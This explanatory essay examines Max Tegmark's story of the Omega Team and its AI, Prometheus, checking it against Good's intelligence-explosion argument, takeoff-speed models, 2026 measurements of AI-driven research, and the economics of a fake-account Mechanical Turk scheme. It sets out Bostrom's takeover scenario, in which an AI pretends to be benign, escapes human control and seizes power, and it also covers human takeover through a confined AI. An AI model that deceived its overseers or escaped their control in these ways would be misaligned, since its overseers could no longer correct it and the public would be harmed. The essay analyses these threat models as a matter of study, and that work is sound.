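# "The Tale of the Omega Team", Max Tegmark's story of a secret AI project that gains control of the world

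## The story and the ideas behind it

"The Tale of the Omega Team" is a short story about a small group of researchers who secretly build a self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) and use it to gain control of the world. It is the prelude to *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2017), an otherwise non-fiction book about where AI might take humanity. Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was then president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation he co-founded that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Knopf published the book in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain in 2017, and a Penguin paperback followed in 2018.

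The title of Tegmark's book, *Life 3.0*, refers to the last of three stages of life. According to Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, Life 1.0 is the basic biological stage, Life 2.0 can change its software (a person can learn a new language) but cannot design its hardware, and Life 3.0 can redesign both. Humans, with their artificial prostheses, reach 2.1 at best. The AI in the story enters the third stage almost at once. It finishes a first redesign of its own program within an hour, and within two years engineers are using its research reports to build it better computers.

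In September 2017 the science magazine Nautilus published the story on its own as *The Last Invention of Man*. This version is close to the full text, but it leaves out part of a passage about the stock market. In the book, the team considers having the AI hack its way to inside information and then trading on it, but drops the idea because it might attract attention. This is the main cut in the magazine version.

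### The plot

The Omega Team works at a company that makes its money from narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The team's job is to pursue the chief executive's dream of general AI. Most of their colleagues see "the Omegas" as dreamers who will always be decades from their goal, and the Omegas encourage this view because they are in fact very close. The chief executive picked them for their ambition and idealism as well as their brilliance. He warns them that if a powerful government found out, it would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead because they believe that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will, a reason Tegmark compares to that of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

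Their AI, which they nickname Prometheus, still lags far behind people in many abilities, including social skills. The Omegas push it to excel at one task, programming AI systems, and then start it.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The Omegas set Prometheus to work on redesigning itself, in a computer cluster with no internet connection. |
| Friday, 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | Version 2.0 is still below human level at programming AI. Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks. |
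| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 begins to earn money through small programs that do paid chores on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Income soon levels off at about $1 million a day. |
| Sunday night | The Omegas watch the first film that Prometheus has made, an animated fantasy-comedy. |
| The next Friday | They open a media company with a streaming site, which offers three animated series. |
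| After one month | The site takes in $10 million a day. |
| After three months | Revenue passes $100 million a day and begins to rival that of Disney and Time Warner. |
| Over the following months | New firms around the world launch batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots that Prometheus invented. The Omegas secretly control them all. |
| Within a year | The Omegas add free news channels without advertisements, which lose money by design and win wide trust. |
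| After about two years | The news channels turn from gaining trust to persuasion. |
| Later, no date | Parties that adopt the Omegas' seven slogans win landslide elections in one country after another. |
| Last, no date | The Humanitarian Alliance, a private body that the Omegas' companies fund, outspends all governments combined and takes over the role of a world government. |

Tegmark times the first day by the hour, the media business by the month and the news strategy by the year, and he gives no dates after the second year. This timeline shows the machine's intelligence growing much faster than the team's power. Prometheus surpasses its makers at their own work in an afternoon, but the Omegas need more than two years, and perhaps many more, before they govern anything. People slow them down, since the team has to wait for engineers to master the new techniques, viewers to trust its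 channels, and elections to take place.

The story ends when a single power runs the planet. In the last line, Tegmark asks what the Omegas' plan was but doesn't answer, so the reader never finds out whether the takeover was a good thing.

### Good's argument

The Omegas bet everything on programming skill because they accept an argument that Irving John Good published in 1965. Tegmark quotes its central passage. Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* says he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published the argument, and credits his paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity.

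Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and held that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", the phrase behind the Nautilus title, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

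Good's premises do not determine how quickly machines would improve. Each new design might come sooner than the one before, or each might be so much harder to find that progress slows even with machines doing the work. Tegmark added the timetable of hours, and the story depends on it far more than on the claim that machines could one day improve machines.

Prometheus also starts out less capable than the machine Good defines, which surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. At launch it is slightly worse than the Omegas even at programming AI, but it works much faster, fitting thousands of person-years of work into the time they take to drink a can of Red Bull. The Omegas expect that a machine with this one skill will improve itself until it can learn all the other useful ones. Good argues instead that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and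 much of his paper sets out a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning and memory.

Good's attitude, though, was close to that of the Omegas. He opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He thought the machine would be dangerous unless it could be kept under control, but valuable enough to build soon.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

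Good described how a machine might become far more intelligent than people, but he left open how it, or its owners, would come to rule them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way this could happen in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines far more intelligent than humans might arise and why they would be hard to control. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from a 2014 online reading group on the book, summarises his scenario in four phases. Tegmark's plot is similar enough that the two can be compared line by line.

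| Phase | Bostrom's scenario | Tegmark's story |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers make a "seed AI", which becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. | The Omegas build Prometheus to excel at programming AI systems. |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and brings about an intelligence explosion. | Prometheus reaches version 10.0 by the first evening. |
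| Covert preparation | The AI forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes human control. | Prometheus draws up a growth plan in its first week. The Omegas carry it out in secret and keep Prometheus locked up. |
| Overt implementation | The AI acts on its plan in the open and perhaps kills the humans at the outset to remove opposition. | The Alliance governs in the open. The Omegas never reveal themselves. |

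Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Tegmark's plot uses five of the six, including intelligence amplification in the weekend of redesign and social manipulation through the persuasive news channels. The Omegas avoid hacking because they think it would draw notice. So the takeover proceeds mostly through buying, selling, broadcasting and voting, though the Omegas bribe people and organise coups where those methods fail.

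The same post quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such dominance. A superintelligent machine might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants do not run the world. Intelligence may still lead to power, but Davis's objection means that nobody can assume it will. After the first weekend, Tegmark's story is almost entirely about turning intelligence into power. At each step, superior thinking has to produce money, patents, trust or votes, each of which depends on what other people do.

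### Takeoff and the decisive lead

A project that gets far enough ahead of its rivals gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), another post from the reading group, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next, which is seldom enough to dominate anyone.

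A leading project's advantage over its rivals could depend on the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI below human level to AI far above it. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Bostrom distinguished three speeds, lasting minutes to days, months or years, and decades or centuries. If a rival is six months behind and takeoff lasts a weekend, the leader has a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff has begun. If takeoff lasts ten years, six months is only a twentieth of it, and the rival can watch, copy, hire away staff or appeal to a government. Tegmark chose a takeoff that lasts a weekend, which is why the Omegas meet no competitor with a comparable machine anywhere in the story. The economist Robin Hanson referred to this speed in the title of his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, since "foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

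When a lead of that kind ends with one group or system in control of the world, the outcome is unipolar. In a multipolar outcome, several powers remain. A related concept is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. The definition does not require an AI or a tyrant. Tegmark's Alliance meets it by the end of the story, after coups and uprisings have removed the last dictators who refused to be bought.

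Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and because it earns the most by selling or leasing its technology. For a team with a billion-dollar budget to outcompete everyone else, he wrote, its productivity would have to rise roughly 10,000-fold, which he called conceivable but unlikely. A reader replied that this requirement was too strong, since controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

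Tegmark's plot is partly an answer to Christiano's point about selling. The Omegas sell films, batteries and medicines all over the world but keep Prometheus and the improved computer hardware to themselves, using the hardware only to upgrade Prometheus. They thus collect the income of a firm that shares its technology while keeping exclusive access to the most capable AI. The plot relies on the uncertain assumption that outsiders would go years without tracing the products back to their source. The size of the jump is also an assumption. If Prometheus had made the Omegas only a hundred times more productive, then by Christiano's arithmetic they would have been one very rich company among many companies.

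### People in place of the machine

Tegmark departs most from Bostrom in who takes over the world. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI acts for itself and deceives humans, including its makers. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus works as an oracle, a system that answers questions and gives advice, and the Omegas decide what to do with the answers. They hide Prometheus from everyone else, but they must also guard against it because they do not know how its goals may change as it redesigns itself. To gain power, they must act on more and more of what Prometheus gives them, but everything they take out of its confinement could give it a way out.

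Bostrom thought this version less likely. According to Grace, he expected people who gained a decisive lead to be less likely than a superintelligent AI to turn it into a singleton, partly because humans are averse to risk. A reader in the discussion gave the example of the United States at the start of the nuclear age, which would probably have declined even odds of world dominance or destruction, while an AI without that aversion might accept them. In Tegmark's story, the chief executive has selected people who are willing to gamble and who believe that if they refuse, someone worse will take control. That is plausible for a handful of people over a weekend, but harder to believe over the years that follow, when they hold enormous wealth and none of them defects or quarrels over the plan.

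Tegmark returns to the Omegas in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* and explores alternatives to the prelude's gentle takeover. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, describes one in which the team uses Prometheus to set up a police state and another in which Prometheus breaks free of the team. Researchers still treat takeover by people and takeover by AI as separate dangers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as its own item among the grand challenges that rapid progress in AI would bring.

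### What Tegmark claims for the story

Tegmark presents the tale as a possibility to examine, not a forecast. Right after it, he asks whether something even remotely like it could happen and, if so, whether the reader would want it to. In chapter 4 he calls such scenarios worth studying "not because they're necessarily the most likely" but because nobody can rule them out, and he promises to "poke holes" in them. He also divides an AI-driven takeover into three steps: build human-level AI, use it to create superintelligence, and then use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world. The story covers the first two steps in a weekend and spends the rest of its length on the third, in the version where people use the superintelligence rather than unleash it.

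A claim that something is possible is modest, so it is hard to refute. If one of the Omegas' businesses could not work, a defender can say that Prometheus would have found another, and the Omegas do consider computer games, software and share trading before they settle on films. But Tegmark also gave a particular order of steps, with sums of money and dates, which can be compared with what AI systems, markets, voters and governments have done since 2017.

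The comparison begins with whether a program slightly worse than its makers at writing AI could overtake them between breakfast and mid-afternoon on the first Friday. The next questions are whether an online labour market would pay out a million dollars a day to workers who do not exist, and whether audiences and journalists would accept a studio whose artists nobody has met. Inventions raise a different difficulty, because patents, clinical trials and factories bring a company before officials who ask who owns it. Later the plan needs news channels that can move elections in many countries, and governments that let a private alliance take over their work. Throughout, the Omegas have to keep the secret, stay ahead of every other laboratory, and keep control of a machine they do not fully understand.

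## A weekend of self-improvement

When the Omegas start Prometheus on Friday morning, their families and friends think the team is on a weekend company retreat. The machine fills long rows of racks in a locked room. It is offline, so it learns from a local copy of much of the web. In the Nautilus version, this copy includes Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter, much of Facebook and a selection of YouTube videos.

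Each redesign takes an hour or slightly more. The first takes an hour, the next three, up to version 5.0, take four hours in total, and the five after that, up to version 10.0, take about six hours if night falls at eight. Tegmark writes that progress seems to be accelerating by the afternoon, but at this steady pace any acceleration has to come from larger gains per version.

If each version is twice as good as the last, nine redesigns would make Prometheus 512 times better by evening. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that scale, Prometheus would make almost seven years of progress in a day.

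Prometheus does "thousands of person-years" of work in the time it takes to finish one energy drink. If that means two thousand person-years in ten minutes, the hour-long first redesign took 12,000 person-years, yet version 2.0 is only slightly better than its predecessor. Either the first Prometheus is a much weaker researcher than its speed suggests, or something other than thinking time limits its progress.

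Tegmark's timetable works only if thinking is the slow part of AI research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, a machine that thinks faster gains little. The Omegas do not build new computers until months later, so every gain that weekend has to come from software. They also count on a machine that excels at programming AI to learn other skills from stored data within hours.

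### How improvement can speed up

Economists use a simple model of research to study this kind of feedback. Let A be the quality of the AI software and I the total research put into it so far. The model assumes A = I^r, where r measures the return to research. Doubling the total research doubles the software's quality if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2. Now suppose that the AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, so that research per hour is proportional to A.

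To double A, the AI has to multiply the total research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what this means for different values of r. The last column is based on an assumed first doubling time of about seven and a half months. That is the pace of recent years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues use this threefold estimate, which comes from Anson Ho and others.

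| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the whole explosion | First doubling for a 48-hour explosion | Length of the explosion from the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | No explosion | None | None |
| 1 | The same length | No explosion, only steady growth | None | None |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9.2 times the first doubling | About 5 hours | Nearly 6 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.4 times the first doubling | About 14 hours | About 26 months |

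When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite. At r = 2 that fraction is about 0.71, and the total is 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. In the equations, quality becomes infinite at the end of that time, though real software would reach some limit earlier. When r is below 1, progress slows even though machines do all the work.

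The starting pace matters more to Tegmark's timetable than r does. If the first doubling takes an hour, Prometheus can double thirteen times in 45 hours even at r = 0.8, becoming about 8,000 times better. If the first doubling takes seven and a half months, which is the recent pace, an explosion at r = 2 takes more than two years. To finish in 48 hours, Prometheus would have to start about 400 times faster.

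### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r well. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability in their estimates lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. They warn that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

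Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to triple each year, which gives r = 1, the threshold above which progress in an AI-run laboratory would keep accelerating and below which it would slow down. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because researchers measured different parts of the training process. If research effort still triples each year, those estimates give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

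Even researchers who take a software explosion seriously envisage something slower than Tegmark's weekend. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates count only gains from software, so growth in computing power would add further progress. Ten years of progress in one is a tenfold speed-up, while Prometheus's first day is a speed-up of more than two thousandfold if each version doubles in quality.

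### Experiments and computing power

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait an hour for an hour-long experiment. In AI research, an experiment usually means changing something about how a model is built or trained, then training it to see whether it learns better. This takes a lot of computing power, or "compute". Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. Prometheus must run its own thinking, its experiments and the training of each new version on one cluster.

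How much this slows an AI researcher depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher might choose experiments more wisely, or learn as much from small experiments as from large ones. If so, better thinking will keep producing gains on fixed hardware. But if each new idea needs its own large test, the hardware will limit how quickly ideas can be tested. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this question using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

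OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The willingness to give up a larger share of headcount suggests that compute is somewhat scarcer. But hypothetical answers are weak evidence, and neither figure suggests that researchers could do without compute.

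Defenders of the story can point out that if Prometheus needs half as much compute to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The extra experiments help if small models are a good guide to large ones. Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore fully benefit only developers who also use more compute.

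Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which only more hardware helps. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. Prometheus, with its single cluster, could reach such a ceiling on Friday afternoon. But the pattern may also reflect what developers chose to look for. Because they expected more compute every year, they had little reason to search for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount, but Prometheus would have a strong incentive to find them.

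Progress may also stall because AI improves some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute. If Prometheus makes one of them need almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows as the neglected parts become the bottleneck. A spurt would look to the Omegas just like the start of an intelligence explosion, because version 5.0 could beat all their benchmarks in either case.

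People can also be the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the AI company Anthropic found human code review became the constraint once its Claude models were writing more of the code. The Omegas avoid this delay by letting Prometheus redesign itself without anyone checking the code, but they give up their chance to understand what they are running.

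Most versions of the model also leave out the delay before an improvement becomes useful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity, and a "frontier hardness" that makes each new improvement more difficult. Prometheus has a delay of about an hour, in which it must design, train, test and start the next version. Training a leading model today takes weeks or months, so Prometheus could not complete even one cycle in a weekend unless it could modify itself without a long training run.

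### Learning everything else from stored data

The Omegas also need Prometheus to become good at far more than AI research. On Friday it learns to read and write and gets through all of Wikipedia and a few million books. By Sunday morning it can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, including the time to read the reviews and any book the film is based on. After a few hundred films, which take several hours at that speed, it can predict quite well what reviews a film will get.

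Film criticism suits this method because the stored data include both films and people's verdicts on them, so Prometheus can check its guesses. It would get less feedback on other skills. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of text and the costly material that developers use in later stages of training. If he is right, a larger store of data would not be enough, and an offline machine would have to create much of its own training material. AI systems might learn to do that.

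Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help an AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in a self-sustaining way in the near term, especially in mathematics, software and other tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. An AI could then become superb at AI research while remaining mediocre at much else. They also describe how a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples, which would quickly make narrow progress broad. The Omegas are betting on this, and in Tegmark's story it happens by Sunday.

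### The debate over takeoff speed

People argued about these questions long before anyone could measure the feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and debated the subject with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would differ from all earlier progress. Evolution shaped the human brain, and human brains produced science and tools, but scientists could not use those tools to redesign their own brains. An AI that can rewrite its own program does not have this limit. Yudkowsky thought that this cycle of self-improvement would either stall or accelerate rapidly, and that smooth, moderate growth would require an unlikely balance between the two.

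In the model above, the balance is at r = 1, and Yudkowsky is right that this is a single point. But his argument supports an eventual explosion better than a fast one, because an explosion can run away in the mathematical sense and still take a long time. At r = 1.05, each doubling is only 3% shorter than the last, and the whole explosion lasts about 31 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes seven and a half months, as it has recently, that is about 19 years.

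Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one team could pull away from everyone else by its own efforts. He thought past growth came from many small innovations that people across the economy made, copied and traded. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with each project depending on tools and knowledge from all the others. He still thought growth could become very fast. In "Economics of the Singularity", a 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he extrapolated from the earlier transitions to farming and industry to a world economy that might double in a week to a month. Prometheus starts with the world's published knowledge on its disks, but during the weekend it has to make every further discovery alone.

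Paul Christiano made a different argument for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, he argued, someone will probably build one that is a little worse, and people will use it. AI would therefore speed up research and the economy gradually, well before it surpassed humans. By his proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring much faster growth than any in history.

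Christiano's argument exposes a gap in the story. Prometheus is slightly worse than the Omegas on Friday morning but vastly faster. It was presumably almost as good and just as fast on Thursday, and on the Thursday before, so it should already have been doing much of the team's research. The Omegas could have prevented this by keeping it switched off for safety, but Tegmark gives no sign that they did.

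Yudkowsky's side has often answered with the example of humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar although only humans have built a technological civilisation. A small improvement might likewise carry an AI past some threshold. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it left easy gains unused. AI developers work hard to make each system useful, so they are unlikely to leave such large gains until the last step. Christiano's argument seems the stronger one where many companies compete to sell better AI, but it has less force for a type of algorithm that nobody has tried.

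Experts still disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Participants were divided on the question, but the organisers concluded that the possibility warranted preparation.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

A talk published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* urged AI companies to watch for early signs of acceleration. They could track the pace of software progress, test whether AI systems can complete hard research tasks alone, and measure how much AI raises their employees' productivity. By late 2026, figures were available for all three, though most came from the companies themselves.

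Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That month, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude either collaborated with people or led. About 30,000 agents were then working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic found no area of its AI research at AL5, whereas Prometheus operates at that level from its first minute.

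OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It later published estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

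TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents still had trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that some work that looked complete contained errors that took people considerable effort to fix. Prometheus works so quickly that it loses little time on some bad experiments, but it needs to recognise which results are wrong. Otherwise it could spend thousands of person-years building on a mistake.

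AI systems come closest to Prometheus in making training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that in an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI went from roughly human results to far better ones in less than a year, though on a narrow task with a clear score. Anthropic's overall progress did not become anywhere near 52 times faster, because faster code does not speed up the other parts of AI development.

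The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to information about training and computing capacity, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and found that growth in compute did not explain the speed-up.

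This is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but the estimate is uncertain. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the real gain, and progress in the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could also redact confidential material, and according to Diario Popular, METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual.

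A speed-up does not have to sustain itself. Progress could double in pace and then stay there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether each gain in AI capability raises research productivity enough to produce a still faster gain next time, without more people or more compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and multiply three quantities:

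- the return to research, which they put at 1;
- the rise in research effort for each extra point on the index;
- the rise in the index as algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the February 2025 model, when the benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

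The engineers' answers probably overstate the gain. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. If the true gain was twofold, that is about 4% a point.

But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, as Ho estimated in 2026, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%. A 9% gain would then be enough to sustain the loop. The conclusion that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers outside the companies cannot measure accurately because they do not know how much compute recent models used.

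Even if the loop became self-sustaining, the explosion would take much longer than Tegmark's weekend. If AI took over all the research at Anthropic, r was 2, and algorithms were already improving at twice the recent pace, the first doubling would take almost four months and the whole explosion about thirteen. Finishing by Sunday would require a first doubling about 200 times shorter, on existing computers.

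## Earning money unseen on an online labour market

By Friday night the Omegas have a machine that is very good at writing AI programs, and they want money without having to ask their company's chief financial officer for it. They use Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that Amazon opened in 2005 for work that people did better than computers. Businesses, called requesters, posted small jobs such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture, and people with worker accounts did them, often for a few cents each. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the site is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. The Omegas instead use people's names to hide that a machine is doing the work.

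### The scheme and its arithmetic

Prometheus 10.0 can handle about half of the site's task categories acceptably well. For each category, it writes a small program that can do only that job, instead of doing the tasks itself. The Omegas run copies of the program on computers they rent from Amazon's own cloud business, under thousands of accounts they opened over the preceding months for invented people. Every dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two dollars from the tasks. Requesters typically pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas then spend the money on more computing and better versions of the programs.

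Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day (2 × 2 × 2) and by about 9% an hour, since the eighth root of 2 is roughly 1.09. Both results match the figures in Nautilus. Tegmark does not say how much the team starts with, but the sum can be estimated from his figure of $1 million in profit on Sunday. Suppose the Omegas start at eight on Friday evening with a sum S and reinvest everything. After three cycles, on Saturday evening, they have 8S. The next three cycles, ending on Sunday evening, bring profits of 8S, 16S and 32S, or 56S in total. For that total to be $1 million, they must start with about $18,000.

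A few well-paid engineers could raise that from their savings. The timing is tighter, because more than half of the profit arrives with the last payment, on the evening the team watches the film that the profit pays for. But Amazon usually bills cloud customers monthly, so the Omegas could have made the film on credit. The twofold return lasts only while nobody else has such programs. If competitors ran similar ones, requesters could cut what they paid until it barely covered the cost of computing.

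### How large the market was

Income levels off at about $1 million a day because the Omegas are using up the supply of tasks and do not want to attract attention. Measurements of MTurk from the years just before the book came out provide a check on this limit.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated the number of workers with a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes and recorded how often the same people answered. In April 2015, 2,812 workers took part. In June, 593 of the 2,828 responses, about 21%, came from people who had also answered in April. If the April group made up 21% of all workers, there were about 13,400 in total. This estimate is much too low, because the most active workers tend to turn up in both months. After allowing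 for uneven activity, the researchers estimated that about 179,000 people had worked on the site over the whole period and about 2,450 were available at any one time.

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured pay with a browser extension that logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and the mean was $3.13 to $3.48, depending on how the researchers counted overlapping tasks and the gaps between tasks. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work.

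If 2,450 people are working at any given time, the total is 58,800 hours of work a day. The table shows this total multiplied by two measures of pay, along with a separate estimate that does not depend on the figure of 2,450.

| Basis of the estimate | Value of all work on MTurk per day |
|---|---|
| 2,450 workers at any time, at the mean worker's hourly pay | $184,000 to $205,000 |
| 2,450 workers at any time, at the average requester's hourly rate | $681,000 |
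| 100,000 to 200,000 workers, each earning $1.38 a day | $138,000 to $276,000 |

The last row is useful because the figure of 2,450 is doubtful. One survey every 15 minutes allows only 2,880 answers in 30 days, so the estimate may partly reflect how many surveys the researchers posted. The $1.38 comes from Hara and colleagues, whose workers earned $95.96 each on average and used the extension for about 70 days. But this method makes the market look bigger than it was, because people who install such an extension are probably busier than most, and because roughly half of all workers left the site each year, so they were not all there at once.

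MTurk was therefore probably worth a few hundred thousand dollars a day in 2017, and even the most generous estimate is below $1 million. Prometheus can do only half of the task categories. If the market was worth $250,000 a day, the Omegas could earn at most about $125,000, and it would take them eight days to earn what Tegmark has them earn in one. A defender could reply that requesters would have posted more work if they had got results faster, or that the site had grown by the unnamed year in which the story takes place. Correcting the error would do little harm to the plan, since it would delay the first film by about a week.

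### Accounts, identity checks and payment

The earnings needed per account are a bigger problem than the size of the market. To make $1 million a day with 5,000 accounts, each account would have to earn $200 a day. A person on average pay would earn about $80 by working all 24 hours.

Amazon's rules as of July 2026 would have made such accounts hard to open and slow to pay out. Some of these rules may have been looser in 2017.

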